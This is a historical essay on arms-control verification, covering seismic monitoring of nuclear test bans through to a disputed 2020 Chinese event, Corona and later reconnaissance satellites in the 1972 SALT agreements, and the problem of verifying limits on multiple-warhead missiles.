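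The two governments tried it out in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists came to Nevada in August to observe and measure an American test, and Americans did the same at a Soviet test in Kazakhstan on 14 September. In Nevada, American cable measurements put the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismologists, working from distant stations, had put the same explosion at 140. The State Department insisted that the test conformed to the treaty, and it probably did. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a reading of 155 kilotons is compatible with a true yield as low as about 120. A later seismic analysis put the Soviet test at about 112 kilotons.

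The result supported *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which had found that the cables would not be much better than seismology once the site was calibrated. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests, and for four of them a Norwegian station had usable records of a wave that travels through the crust. The estimates from those records were all within a factor of 1.3 of the published yields, the accuracy claimed for the cables.

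CORRTEX also needs the host to announce the test and allow drilling beside it, so it cannot detect a secret one. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw this as a virtue, because time spent on CORRTEX delayed a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that delay was the main purpose of the whole dispute. Neither was neutral, since van der Vink had directed the congressional study and Paine worked for the group that set up the Kazakh stations, but Gaffney, who was on the other side, described the same motive.

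New verification rules for the 1974 treaty followed. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990, and it entered into force that year. During the 14-year wait, the United States carried out about 220 tests and the Soviet Union about 278. The more lasting result was the precedent of allowing foreign instruments and observers at a nuclear test site.

### The 1996 treaty

The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990. Protests in Kazakhstan had by then made the main Soviet test site unusable, and the Kazakh government closed it in 1991. In 1992 the US Congress imposed a nine-month halt to testing, which President Clinton extended. Negotiations on a complete ban began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) recounts how China and France strained the talks by announcing that they needed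 more tests first. The talks ended in August 1996 without consensus because India objected. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, however small. In practice, this rules out any experiment that sets off a self-sustaining, growing chain reaction. Laboratories may still compress plutonium with ordinary explosives as long as they don't start such a reaction.

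The treaty also specifies who can order an inspection, which the experts of 1958 had left open. Any party may request one, and 30 of the 51 members of an executive council must approve it, so no single state has a veto. The inspectors may search up to 1,000 square kilometres.

A permanent organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs the International Monitoring System. The network uses seismometers, underwater microphones that listen for explosions at sea, and infrasound stations that pick up very low sound waves in the air. It also has radionuclide stations, which filter the air for radioactive particles and gases, as American weather planes did in 1949. Its designers aimed to detect an explosion of about one kiloton anywhere on earth. The CTBTO had certified 300 of the planned 337 facilities by June 2020 (CTBTO, 2020) and 307 by February 2026 (CTBTO, 2026). At that pace the network would take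 more than 20 years to finish, but it already works without the missing sites. Its detection threshold is roughly 500 tonnes of TNT, about 3 per cent of the Hiroshima yield, which is better than the design goal.

The system's real trial came in North Korea, where it detected all six declared tests from 2006 to 2017. The first had a magnitude of about 4.1 and a yield below one kiloton, and took place when the network was still far from complete. The last had a magnitude of about 6.1, which would correspond to a yield of about 160 kilotons in Kazakhstan and about 490 by the Nevada formula. North Korea has never released a yield that would allow outsiders to calibrate its site, so published estimates of the last test's yield still differ widely, though nobody doubts that it was a nuclear explosion.

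### Why it is not in force

The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors in the 1990s, have ratified it. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2008) counted 35 that had ratified and nine that had not. The count is the same in 2026, because Indonesia ratified in 2012 and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The other eight that have not ratified are the United States, China, Israel, Egypt, Iran, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The Russian daily Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported that 179 countries in total had ratified by September 2026, but ratifications by states outside the 44 cannot bring the treaty into force.

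The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in October 1999. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests and that the United States could not be sure its own weapons worked without testing them. Better sensors could have answered only the first objection. On the second, Caspar Weinberger, a former Secretary of Defense, said testing was the only assurance that the weapons would work. The government's programme for maintaining warheads by computer simulation and laboratory experiment was then only a few years old.

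If monitoring was good enough by the late 1960s, as Richards and Zavales judge, the treaty lag for a complete ban is now close to 60 years. Yet most of the testing the treaty forbids has stopped, and only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998.

### The tremors of 22 June 2020

That restraint came into question on 30 October 2025, when President Trump said the United States would start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that the order went to the Pentagon, although the Department of Energy conducts nuclear tests. It was unclear whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights, and later statements by senior officials did not clarify this. Trump also accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test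 ban treaty*).

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had muffled it by decoupling. The Chinese foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for American tests (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). Another American official, Christopher Yeaw, later put the event at 09:18 Greenwich time, with a magnitude of 2.75, and said there was very little possibility that it was anything but an explosion.

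The CTBTO first said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. Eleven days later, in answer to further questions, it confirmed two very small events 12 seconds apart at 09:18, far below 500 tonnes, and said its data could not establish their cause. The two statements are compatible because the system had detected events it could not identify.

NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, also found a signal. The surface-wave comparison from the Vela years doesn't work for an event this small, so analysts compare compression waves with shear waves, which shake the rock sideways. Explosions tend to produce relatively strong compression waves, as this event did. But a small earthquake can look the same from one direction, and NORSAR had good data from only one station. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, told NPR that NORSAR could neither confirm nor deny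 a test (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

The location is no clearer. The CTBTO's coordinates lie more than 100 kilometres from China's Lop Nur test site, according to *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) from JIIA, a Japanese research institute. An explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity can produce two jolts in quick succession, but the estimated positions of these two are about 60 kilometres apart. That distance would rule out a collapse if the positions were accurate, though they may not be, because the signals were so weak.

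Even the size depends on an assumption about the cavity. The Kazakh formula, stretched far below the explosions it came from, turns a magnitude of 2.75 into about 5 tonnes, and NORSAR's own range is 3 to 15. If somebody muffled the explosion, the real yield was larger:

| Assumed setting | Reduction in signal | Real yield |
|---|---|---|
| Packed tightly in rock | none | about 5 tonnes |
| Cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | about 110 to 220 tonnes |
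| Cavity in salt | 70 times | about 380 tonnes |

China's known tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock, where muffling works less well than in salt. The middle row would fit DiNanno's claim that China was preparing tests in the hundreds of tonnes, but it would fit equally well with no test at all, because the calculation assumes an explosion. How much the event would matter also depends on the uncertain muffling factor. According to a US National Academies assessment that Liang cites, tests under 100 tonnes are useful mainly for safety and for simple low-yield weapons, while those between 100 tonnes and a kiloton can help improve warhead designs.

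More careful processing can lower the threshold. Two explosions or earthquakes in nearly the same place leave nearly the same pattern on a distant seismometer, so an analyst can slide the record of an old event along new data and look for a match, even when the new signal is almost lost in the noise. At known test sites this may reveal explosions of a few tonnes. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, applied this method to three days of CTBTO data from the region, using 76 past events as patterns. The standard bulletin listed one event in the area, more than an hour after the alleged test. The matching method produced 30 candidates, 12 of them on 22 June, mostly at places with a history of activity and at hours that suggest mining. A lower threshold therefore gives analysts more events to explain. A match also requires an earlier event nearby, so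 the method may fail if a government digs a cavity at a new site.

Radioactive gas could prove that an explosion was nuclear, which seismic signals alone cannot do. Kitov estimates that a one-kiloton test could be hidden in a cavity about 20 metres in radius, but warns that vapour may seep up through cracks in hard rock. On-site inspectors would have the best chance of detecting it if they arrived before the gases decayed, which takes weeks or months. The CTBTO notes that the treaty's tools for resolving such disputes can be used only once the treaty is in force. American senators who rejected it partly because small tests might go undetected therefore also blocked those inspections.

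By November 2026 the main nuclear powers had still not openly resumed explosive testing. That month the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, warned that a new test could set off a "domino effect", according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *《全面禁止核试验条约》组织* (2026). American scientists had meanwhile returned to a problem first explored with Vela's chemical explosions in 1959. On 30 September 2026 they set off conventional explosives with radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel to get better at detecting decoupled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

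## Reconnaissance satellites and the 1972 SALT agreements

Seismologists could study Soviet bomb tests from outside the country, but counting Soviet missiles required looking inside it. In 1953 a CIA analyst described reliable intelligence on Soviet long-range nuclear plans as "practically non-existent", according to Steury's short history of Corona, the first American reconnaissance satellite (*A Tribute to the People of the Air Force Satellite Control Facility*, 2007). American aircraft had flown along the Soviet borders since 1950, but air defences usually kept them out of the interior, where most of the missile programme was.

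### From Open Skies to the missile gap

Eisenhower proposed Open Skies at the Geneva summit of July 1955. The proposal included photographic flights and an exchange of plans of military installations. Khrushchev, then head of the Soviet Communist Party, dismissed it as a scheme for spying.

Eisenhower's government then took the photographs without permission. Early in 1956 it released balloons carrying cameras west of the Soviet Union, let them drift across the country and recovered them over the Pacific. According to Steury, they brought back pictures of forests and farmland and nothing of intelligence value. The U-2 spy plane, which flew too high for Soviet fighters, began its flights over the country on 4 July 1956. It made 24 flights over four years and photographed about a million square miles, roughly an eighth of the country. The flights stopped after Soviet forces shot down a U-2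 on 1 May 1960.

Analysts had to guess what was in the rest. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, a CIA memorandum of May 1961, lists the forecasts that American agencies had made a year earlier. The CIA expected 150 Soviet intercontinental missiles to be ready on their launchers by mid-1961, the Air Force 200, and the Army and Navy 50. Their forecasts for mid-1963 ran from 200 to 700. The United States was only beginning to deploy such missiles, and politicians called the expected Soviet lead the "missile gap", which Kennedy campaigned on in 1960.

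### Film from orbit

Corona began as a separate project in 1958, under a CIA official named Richard Bissell. The satellites used ordinary film, which had to come back to earth before anyone could look at it. The steps were these:

1. A rocket put the satellite into an orbit over the poles, about 100 nautical miles (185 kilometres) up. The camera swept from side to side as the satellite moved forward.
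2. At the end of the mission the satellite tilted its nose 60 degrees downwards and released a capsule holding the exposed film.
3. Small rockets spun the capsule to keep it steady, a larger one slowed it so that it fell out of orbit, and others stopped the spin.
4. The capsule dropped its heat shield and opened its parachutes.
5. An Air Force cargo plane near Hawaii caught it in the air with a hook slung beneath the aircraft. If the plane missed, a ship could pick the capsule out of the sea.

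A failure at any step could lose the film. Crews missed 25 of their first 74 practice catches, and one early capsule came down near Spitsbergen in the Arctic, far from the planes waiting to catch it. The Air Force told the public that the launches were for a scientific programme called Discoverer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold* (1995) reports that fourteen launches and more than eighteen months passed before a capsule came back intact, on 12 August 1960. It contained an American flag and no film. A second capsule, launched on 18 August, returned film covering more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. The first picture showed a bomber base in the far north-east of the Soviet Union.

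The early cameras could show a large building but not a truck. The magazine's figures show how far the system improved:

| | First film mission, 1960 | Last years, to 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest object visible | 35 to 40 feet (11 to 12 metres) | 6 to 10 feet (2 to 3 metres) |
| Film carried | about 10 pounds | 80 pounds |
| Time in orbit | about a day | up to 19 days |
| Area photographed, square nautical miles | 1.65 million | 8.4 million |

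A second satellite, GAMBIT, first flew in 1963 and took much more detailed pictures. Corona searched the country for new sites, and GAMBIT photographed the interesting ones closely enough for analysts to estimate, for example, a missile's range.

### How the estimate fell

Estimates of Soviet missile strength were already falling before satellites had covered most of the country. In the summer of 1961, officials' estimates of the number of Soviet intercontinental launchers ranged from "a few" to 125, according to a memorandum published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. The decisive revision came that September in the national estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the same office has published.

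| Source of the figure | Soviet intercontinental launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force forecast, 1960 | 200 |
| CIA forecast, 1960 | 150 |
| Army and Navy forecast, 1960 | 50 |
| National estimate, June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| National estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 |

Within another year, Steury writes, analysts knew that the Soviet Union had only four operational missiles of this kind. He credits Corona, though the September estimate also relied on new information about Soviet missile tests. Launch sites in the field closely resembled those at the test ranges, so analysts knew what to look for in the photographs. They found five confirmed or possible complexes, two of them in places nobody had suspected.

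The same photographs confirmed the existing estimate that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, which were aimed mainly at Europe. They also showed that most or all of these missiles used fixed sites, whereas analysts had believed that they moved with mobile units.

In September 1961, American intelligence had good coverage of just over half the areas where long-range missiles were most likely to be. The upper figure of 25 allowed for sites the cameras had missed. Coverage improved quickly, and by the end of 1963 the CIA reported that it had photographed all the large cities, all the heavy-bomber bases, all but one of the key submarine bases, and the missile complexes.

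The photographs were much less useful for predicting future forces. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, an agency history, finds that estimates made in the 1960s were more accurate for the near term than for several years ahead, and tended to underestimate later Soviet forces. Photographs could show silos already dug, but in 1961 the Soviet leaders may not yet have decided how many more to build.

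### Why silos could be counted

During the 1960s both countries moved their long-range missiles into silos, underground concrete shafts with heavy lids. A silo protects its missile unless a warhead lands very close, so its owner has little need to hide it. Silos also cannot be moved, and building one requires clearing land, digging a deep shaft, pouring concrete and laying roads that can carry a missile. The work takes so long that a satellite has many chances to see it.

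A rough calculation shows how much the slowness helps. The authors of the 1961 estimate thought that a fast Soviet programme might cut the time needed to prepare a launch site to about 18 months. Late in the decade, American planners expected to fly four search missions a year. Six missions would therefore pass over a site while it was under construction. Suppose cloud hid the site on half of them, at random. The chance that it would escape all six is

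(1/2)^6 = 1/64, or about 1.6 per cent

A state that wanted a useful advantage would need dozens of extra silos, and the chance of hiding all of them would be far smaller than the chance of hiding one. By 1968 analysts were confident enough to report that the Soviet Union had started no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year. Intelligence officers rarely make such flat negative statements, and this one depended on the belief that the Corona satellites would have photographed any new complex.

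This logic worked for launchers. It did not work for the number of warheads inside a missile, or for a missile on a truck.

### Giving up the demand for inspectors

The United States kept asking for inspectors for years after its Corona satellites began working. In January 1964, President Johnson proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers. That June, officials planning how to verify it were still discussing spot inspections and whether inspectors would also need aircraft, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Actions*.

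*The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977) traces how the United States dropped its demand for inspectors in stages. From 1965 some American officials argued that the country could check limits on launchers without on-site inspections. In October 1967 Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, publicly suggested that it could avoid the dispute over inspection by relying on its own means of verification. By the second half of 1968 the government was privately willing to accept an agreement without close inspection. Officially, it kept asking for inspectors until 1970, when the Soviet side refused to discuss them any further.

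Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, agreed by letter in June 1968 to announce talks on missiles. Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August, just before the two leaders could announce a summit and the opening of the talks. The talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969, under President Nixon.

By then the main risk to the satellites was the American budget. Nixon's administration had cancelled HEXAGON, a planned satellite that would photograph areas as large as Corona did in about as much detail as GAMBIT. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* recounts how a CIA official, Roland Inlow, quickly wrote a series of papers pointing out that the American proposals for the talks all assumed that HEXAGON, which had not yet flown, would be available. Nixon restored it and cancelled a manned military space station instead. HEXAGON first flew in June 1971, eleven months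 before the signing.

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which managed the satellites, was less confident than the diplomats about monitoring a treaty. It calculated that the most demanding version would require six HEXAGON and six GAMBIT missions a year instead of four of each, at an extra cost of $144 million. Its representatives complained that other agencies were describing its abilities on its behalf, and one wrote that the office was trying to moderate the "patent optimism" in the papers under review. The NRO also worried that a treaty could restrict its own operations. One proposal for stopping tests of missiles with several warheads was to ban the release of several objects in space, a rule HEXAGON would have broken because it carried four film capsules.

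### What the 1972 agreements limited

Nixon and Brezhnev signed two documents in Moscow on 26 May 1972, and both entered into force on 3 October. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred nationwide missile defences. It allowed each side to defend only its capital and one field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut the two sites to one. The treaty rested on the idea that a country facing strong defences would build more missiles to get through them.

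The second document, the Interim Agreement, covered the missiles themselves and was to last five years while the two sides negotiated something better. Its main rule was that neither side could start building additional fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. It also froze the number of launchers on submarines, but let each side add some if it scrapped older launchers.

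| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers, finished or under construction | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers allowed after scrapping older ones | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

The submarine figures are in a protocol to the Interim Agreement. The agreement's text gives no figures for land-based launchers and simply bans new ones. The official American commentary describes the Soviet total as an estimate. The United States therefore had to rely on its own photographs to establish the starting number and to detect any later increase.

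Two further rules covered the size of the missiles. Neither side could convert launchers for light or older missiles into launchers for modern heavy ones, such as the Soviet SS-9, and neither could "significantly" enlarge its silos. The delegations agreed that this meant an increase of no more than 10 to 15 per cent in a silo's dimensions. If a builder made a silo 15 per cent wider and 15 per cent deeper, its volume would grow by

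1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.52

or 52 per cent. A state could therefore fit a much larger missile into a silo while staying close to the agreed limit. The Soviet delegation would not agree to a definition of a heavy missile, so the Americans put their own definition into a separate statement. When a senator later asked about bigger Soviet missiles, Defense Secretary Schlesinger said of such statements, "I am not sure what binding force that has on the Soviets."

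### The clause on national technical means

The ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement contain the same three paragraphs on checking:

- Each side will use the "national technical means of verification at its disposal", in a way that is consistent with generally recognised principles of international law.
- Neither will interfere with the other's national technical means when they operate in that way.
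- Neither will use "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification by those means. This does not oblige anyone to change "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices".

The second paragraph of the verification article gave spy satellites new legal protection. Shooting down or blinding a satellite that was operating lawfully would now break a treaty. The third paragraph went further by requiring each side to leave some of its weapons visible to the other's cameras.

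The exception for current practices began as a Soviet idea, which the delegates discussed informally in late 1970. Without it, a shipyard that had always worked under a roof would have had to take the roof off. The exception also created a loophole, because nobody had listed the current practices. The American delegation stated for the record that it attached particular importance to the clause as it applied to submarines that were fitting out or in their berths. Perry reports that by 1977 officials in Washington thought the Soviet Union was taking unfair advantage of the exception.

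The two governments handled such disputes through a Standing Consultative Commission, which could discuss ambiguous activities and unintended interference with satellites but had no inspectors.

Photographs could show whether the Soviet Union was building a new missile defence site, but they were less useful for deciding whether an existing anti-aircraft missile, the SA-5, could be upgraded to stop ballistic missiles. Some American military officials feared that it could, but the CIA doubted it. In June 1970 a Soviet official told the Americans in Vienna that the upgrade would require replacing almost every component. The ABM Treaty dealt with the worry by forbidding both sides to test other missiles or radars "in an ABM mode". The United States would try to detect such tests by intercepting radar and missile signals, partly with satellites that had only just entered service.

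### What negotiators could not say

Neither government had officially admitted to having the satellites that the agreements relied on. Kennedy had imposed secrecy on the American programme early in his presidency because he feared that boasting about it would provoke the Soviet Union into attacking the satellites, as it had attacked the U-2. Some of his advisers objected that secrecy would make the programme look illegal.

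In May 1969 the head of NASA, Thomas Paine, suggested that the agency build an open satellite system solely to check the treaty, so that the existing system could remain secret. If the secret satellites discovered a violation, Washington could use the open ones to justify a public challenge. Nobody took up the idea, and the delegations kept to the vague phrase "national technical means of verification". Perry notes that the Soviets contributed the word "technical".

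Vague language suited both sides, but it left a legal gap. The Soviet delegation indicated informally that the U-2 flights had been espionage and so were not a permissible means of verification. It never explained whether it objected to planes in its airspace or to the detail in their photographs. If detail was the problem, a satellite that took sharper photographs might one day lose its protection. The American government had planned to state on the record that neither side would need to change its current methods, and expected the Soviet delegates not to respond. In February 1972 the Soviet delegates said they would answer that the treaty was adequate as it stood. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Secretary's office still wanted something in writing, but the State Department, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the CIA wanted no formal statement, and the treaty went ahead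 without one.

Two weeks after the signing, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird proposed admitting that the reconnaissance satellites existed. Their existence was already widely known, and he argued that acknowledging it would make it credible that the government could verify the agreements without inspectors. *Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance* (Richelson, 2007) includes documents showing that Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, rejected the proposal. Two years later, CIA director William Colby pointed out that, because of this secrecy, officials who had to answer public questions about verification could either break the rules or appear evasive.

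Secrecy also weakened deterrence. Perry argued that a state deciding whether to cheat acts on what it believes the other side can see, so its beliefs may matter more than the cameras' real performance. And to stop a violation, Washington would have to reveal that it had detected one, and perhaps how. But secrecy also made cheating harder, because a Soviet planner who did not know the cameras' limits could not plan around them. Corona's managers had kept the cameras secret in the 1960s partly to keep anyone from building dummies to fool them.

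President Carter ended the official silence about US reconnaissance satellites on 1 October 1978, in a speech at the Kennedy Space Center. He was about to ask the public to trust a second SALT treaty, and his Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, worried about people who wanted an agreement but feared Soviet cheating. The State Department later found that the harm some officials had predicted from disclosure did not occur.

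### Whether satellites made SALT possible

In 1972, at a classified museum display of Corona equipment, CIA director Richard Helms said that confidence in the intelligence estimates had allowed Nixon to enter the talks and sign the agreement. Helms was praising his own agency's programme, but the record supports part of his claim. The United States would not sign a limit it could not check, the Soviet Union would not admit inspectors, and only satellites could count silos across the whole country, so an agreement of this kind is hard to imagine without them.

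By the time of the 1972 SALT agreements, reconnaissance satellites had been returning film for almost twelve years. It took perhaps five years for their coverage to become good enough to persuade some specialists that inspectors were unnecessary. The remaining seven years of delay, from 1965 to 1972, had other causes.

The most important factor in reaching a freeze was the number of missiles on each side. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union had a handful of intercontinental launchers, and the United States was building hundreds. A freeze then would have left the Soviet Union permanently inferior, however well either side could verify it. The Soviet government built more missiles instead, and by about 1969 it had roughly as many land-based launchers as the United States. A freeze then began to suit the United States, which had stopped adding launchers while Soviet numbers were still rising.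 According to *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), an American briefing paper, the Soviet Union could have had 80 to 85 modern missile submarines within five years without a limit. The agreement held it to 62. The Soviet Union gained recognition as an equal and a higher ceiling on missiles, while the United States kept a lead in warheads, which the agreement did not count.

The Soviet Union also had satellites of its own to protect. It launched its first operational photographic satellite on 28 July 1962, and its complaints about American "space espionage" faded once it was doing the same. In July 1963 Khrushchev suggested to the Belgian foreign minister that satellites could replace inspectors in checking a test ban. Satellites could not have found a small underground test, but he had stopped treating them as an outrage. During the talks in 1970 the Americans noted that the Soviet delegation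 wanted to protect its own satellites. A ban on interference would have been much harder to negotiate if only one side had owned any.

Politics accounted for much of the remaining lag. Khrushchev fell from power in 1964, and his successors were hostile to the American war in Vietnam. According to the Office of the Historian, they put off missile talks for much of Johnson's presidency by linking them to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East. The invasion of Czechoslovakia then delayed the talks by more than another year.

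Reconnaissance satellites were developed for military intelligence before they were used for arms control. Corona cost about $850 million, according to a former CIA official, and its sponsors wanted it to find Soviet missiles and bases, which also helped American planners choose targets. The Soviet government had refused to give away this information under Open Skies, but the satellites had already collected it by 1972. A promise not to interfere with them therefore exposed little that was still hidden, whereas inspectors would have seen much more. Project Vela, by contrast, was research that the government funded largely to make a test ban verifiable.

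Relying on existing satellite programs kept monitoring cheap, since the NRO expected its existing launch schedule to cover the agreements, perhaps at the expense of some other targets. It also meant that treaty monitors depended on an agency with other priorities. In October 1972 Major Harold Coyle, who followed the talks for the NRO, predicted that threats to the United States would continue to determine what the satellites collected, whether or not a treaty covered those threats. Two months earlier Lew Allen, the general in charge of building many of the satellites, had complained that hardly anyone had told him what verifying SALT required.

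## Missiles with several warheads

*Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, a Pentagon history from the OSD Historical Office, notes that the 1972 freeze on missile launchers did not cover warheads or the technology for putting several on one missile. The United States had begun deploying that technology in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in 1974. By 1990 the two countries had about a third more missile launchers than in 1969 and six times as many warheads on them.

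### How one missile hits several targets

An ordinary long-range missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then releases one warhead, which coasts through space for up to half an hour before falling on its target. A multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle system, or MIRV, adds a small steerable platform called a *bus*, and works like this:

1. The main engines burn out and drop away, leaving the bus to coast with the warheads on board.
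2. Small thrusters adjust the bus's speed and direction until it is on course for the first target.
3. The bus releases one warhead and backs away from it.
4. The thrusters adjust the course again, and the bus releases the next warhead towards a different target.

Each warhead coasts so far that changing its speed by ten metres a second can move its landing point by tens of kilometres. The American Minuteman III missile carried three separately aimed warheads, and the Poseidon submarine missile carried ten or more. An older, simpler system on the Polaris A-3 submarine missile scattered three warheads around a single target.

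President Johnson authorised the American programme in January 1965, according to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a study based on American archives. The stated reason was that the Soviet Union might build a missile defence, and several warheads per missile would give its interceptors more targets to hit. MIRVs were also a cheap way to add firepower without digging new silos.

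Missiles with several warheads made it more attractive to strike first. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With single-warhead missiles, it uses two missiles to destroy one. If its missiles carry ten warheads, each can destroy five enemy missiles, along with all the warheads on them. The side that fires second may have few missiles left. *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (2021), an article on the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces website, describes the resulting pressure as "use them or lose them", although it questions the usual argument.

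By the late 1970s many Americans feared that the Soviet Union could destroy about 90 per cent of America's land-based missiles with only 210 of its own. If each Soviet missile carried ten warheads, there would be about two for each of the 1,054 American silos. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, considers the fear overstated, since American submarines and bombers could still have destroyed most of the Soviet economy.

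### What a satellite could not see

A silo looks the same from above whether the missile inside has one warhead or ten, because the warheads sit under a cover at the tip of the missile and the missile sits under a concrete lid. In 1968 a newspaper article, which the CIA filed under the title *Memorandum for the Record from L. K. White*, reported that many scientists feared a return of the uncertainty that had led to billions of dollars of needless weapons. Satellites had only recently ended that uncertainty.

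Flight tests were much easier to observe. A missile under test radios measurements such as engine pressure and acceleration to its engineers, and a rival with antennas in the right place can record these signals, called *telemetry*. Observers can identify the bus because its thrusters fire between warhead releases, and radars near the landing area can track the separate warheads. The United States listened from ground stations, ships and aircraft, and Richelson notes that by 1976 it also listened from satellites.

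*NSSM-28 Report* (Smith, 1969), an interagency study that the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency sent to the White House in May 1969, set out what this meant for a ban. It concluded with high confidence that the United States would detect tests of an accurate Soviet MIRV at least a year before the weapon was ready for use. It found "little prospect" of detecting the deployed weapon by national means alone after testing ended.

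A rough calculation shows why the timing mattered. The American programme called for 52 flight tests. Suppose a rival's sensors were so poor that they identified only one test in five. The chance that all 52 would escape notice is

0.8^52 ≈ 1 in 110,000

A government that settled for a crude weapon after ten tests would have about an 11 per cent chance of escaping detection. A government that had already finished testing would have no tests left to hide. A later ban on tests might slowly weaken its confidence in its stored missiles, but the government could still put them in silos.

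A minority of officials thought a state could develop MIRVs without identifiable tests, though at greater cost and risk. Soviet engineers had also made seven successful flights of a large missile, the SS-9, with three warheads. Most American analysts thought the missile could not aim its warheads separately, but some suspected a crude MIRV. To settle such arguments, a test ban would have had to cover every missile with more than one warhead, including the Polaris A-3, which the US Navy wanted to keep test-firing. The study suggested flying the Polaris with a single warhead instead.

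### The programme outruns the proposal

In January 1967 State Department officials proposed a ban on testing any new strategic weapon, which would have stopped MIRVs before their first flight. The Joint Chiefs answered that such a ban would need inspectors on Soviet soil, although there was evidence that American sensors could monitor compliance from outside the country. The Chiefs approved Johnson's position for the missile talks only after the first MIRV test, on 16 August 1968. The American delegation's instructions allowed for a ban if Moscow proposed one, but the invasion of Czechoslovakia postponed the talks.

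By June 1969 the United States had completed 14 of its 52 tests. Some officials in the programme thought the country might be able to deploy the weapon after the tests scheduled through July. Senator Edward Brooke had asked Nixon in April to propose an immediate joint halt, and Kissinger had advised against it because it would "tie your hand". Gerard Smith, the head of the arms control agency, wanted both sides to "stop where we are", with no MIRVs, no missile defences and no new launchers. The agency estimated that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of 400 SS-9s, for a total of 3,200 accurate warheads aimed at American silos.

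Two of Kissinger's aides came to support a moratorium. The Joint Chiefs objected that it "implies trust". Nixon refused to let Smith present it, and when preliminary talks opened in Helsinki that November, he did not let the American delegation ask what Moscow thought of MIRVs. The Soviet delegates did not raise the subject either.

The interagency study reported the argument of those who opposed a ban on MIRVs. If both sides had MIRVs, neither would build large missile defences, because the warheads would overwhelm them. Negotiators could then limit launchers and ignore warheads. Supporters of a ban replied that banning missile defences would remove the need for MIRVs, and that governments afraid of losing their silos to MIRVs might prepare to launch on warning, with only minutes to decide.

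### April 1970

In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend deployment of offensive and defensive missiles. It did not bind the president. The same month, the two governments made proposals on MIRVs in Vienna:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | banned | allowed |
| Production | allowed | banned |
| Deployment | banned | banned |
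| On-site inspection | required | refused |

Each side proposed a ban that favored it. The United States proposed a ban on testing, which would have constrained it little because it had already tested its MIRV enough to deploy it. The Soviet Union would have had to stop before it had a working MIRV, while American factories could have kept making buses and warheads to store for a breakout. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on production, which would have let its engineers finish their tests while American production stopped. Nobody had a way to check a production ban from outside.

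Both sides proposed to ban deployment, but a deployment ban was not enough by itself. A month earlier, Ronald Spiers, a State Department official, had explained in a memorandum, *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (1970), that checking such a ban would take random inspections of warheads on deployed missiles, which Moscow would almost certainly refuse. He recommended banning flight tests as well, with all permitted missile tests announced beforehand and confined to agreed ranges. He thought national means could monitor this, although the Defense Department thought Soviet testing had already gone too far. Spiers recognised that Moscow might not accept a rule that kept it behind, and called this a "negotiability problem rather than a verification problem".

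The first Minuteman IIIs went into silos in June 1970, and Poseidon went to sea the following March. The Soviet Union was then no longer interested in a ban on flight tests alone and would consider only a complete ban on testing, production and deployment.

### Did verification sink the ban?

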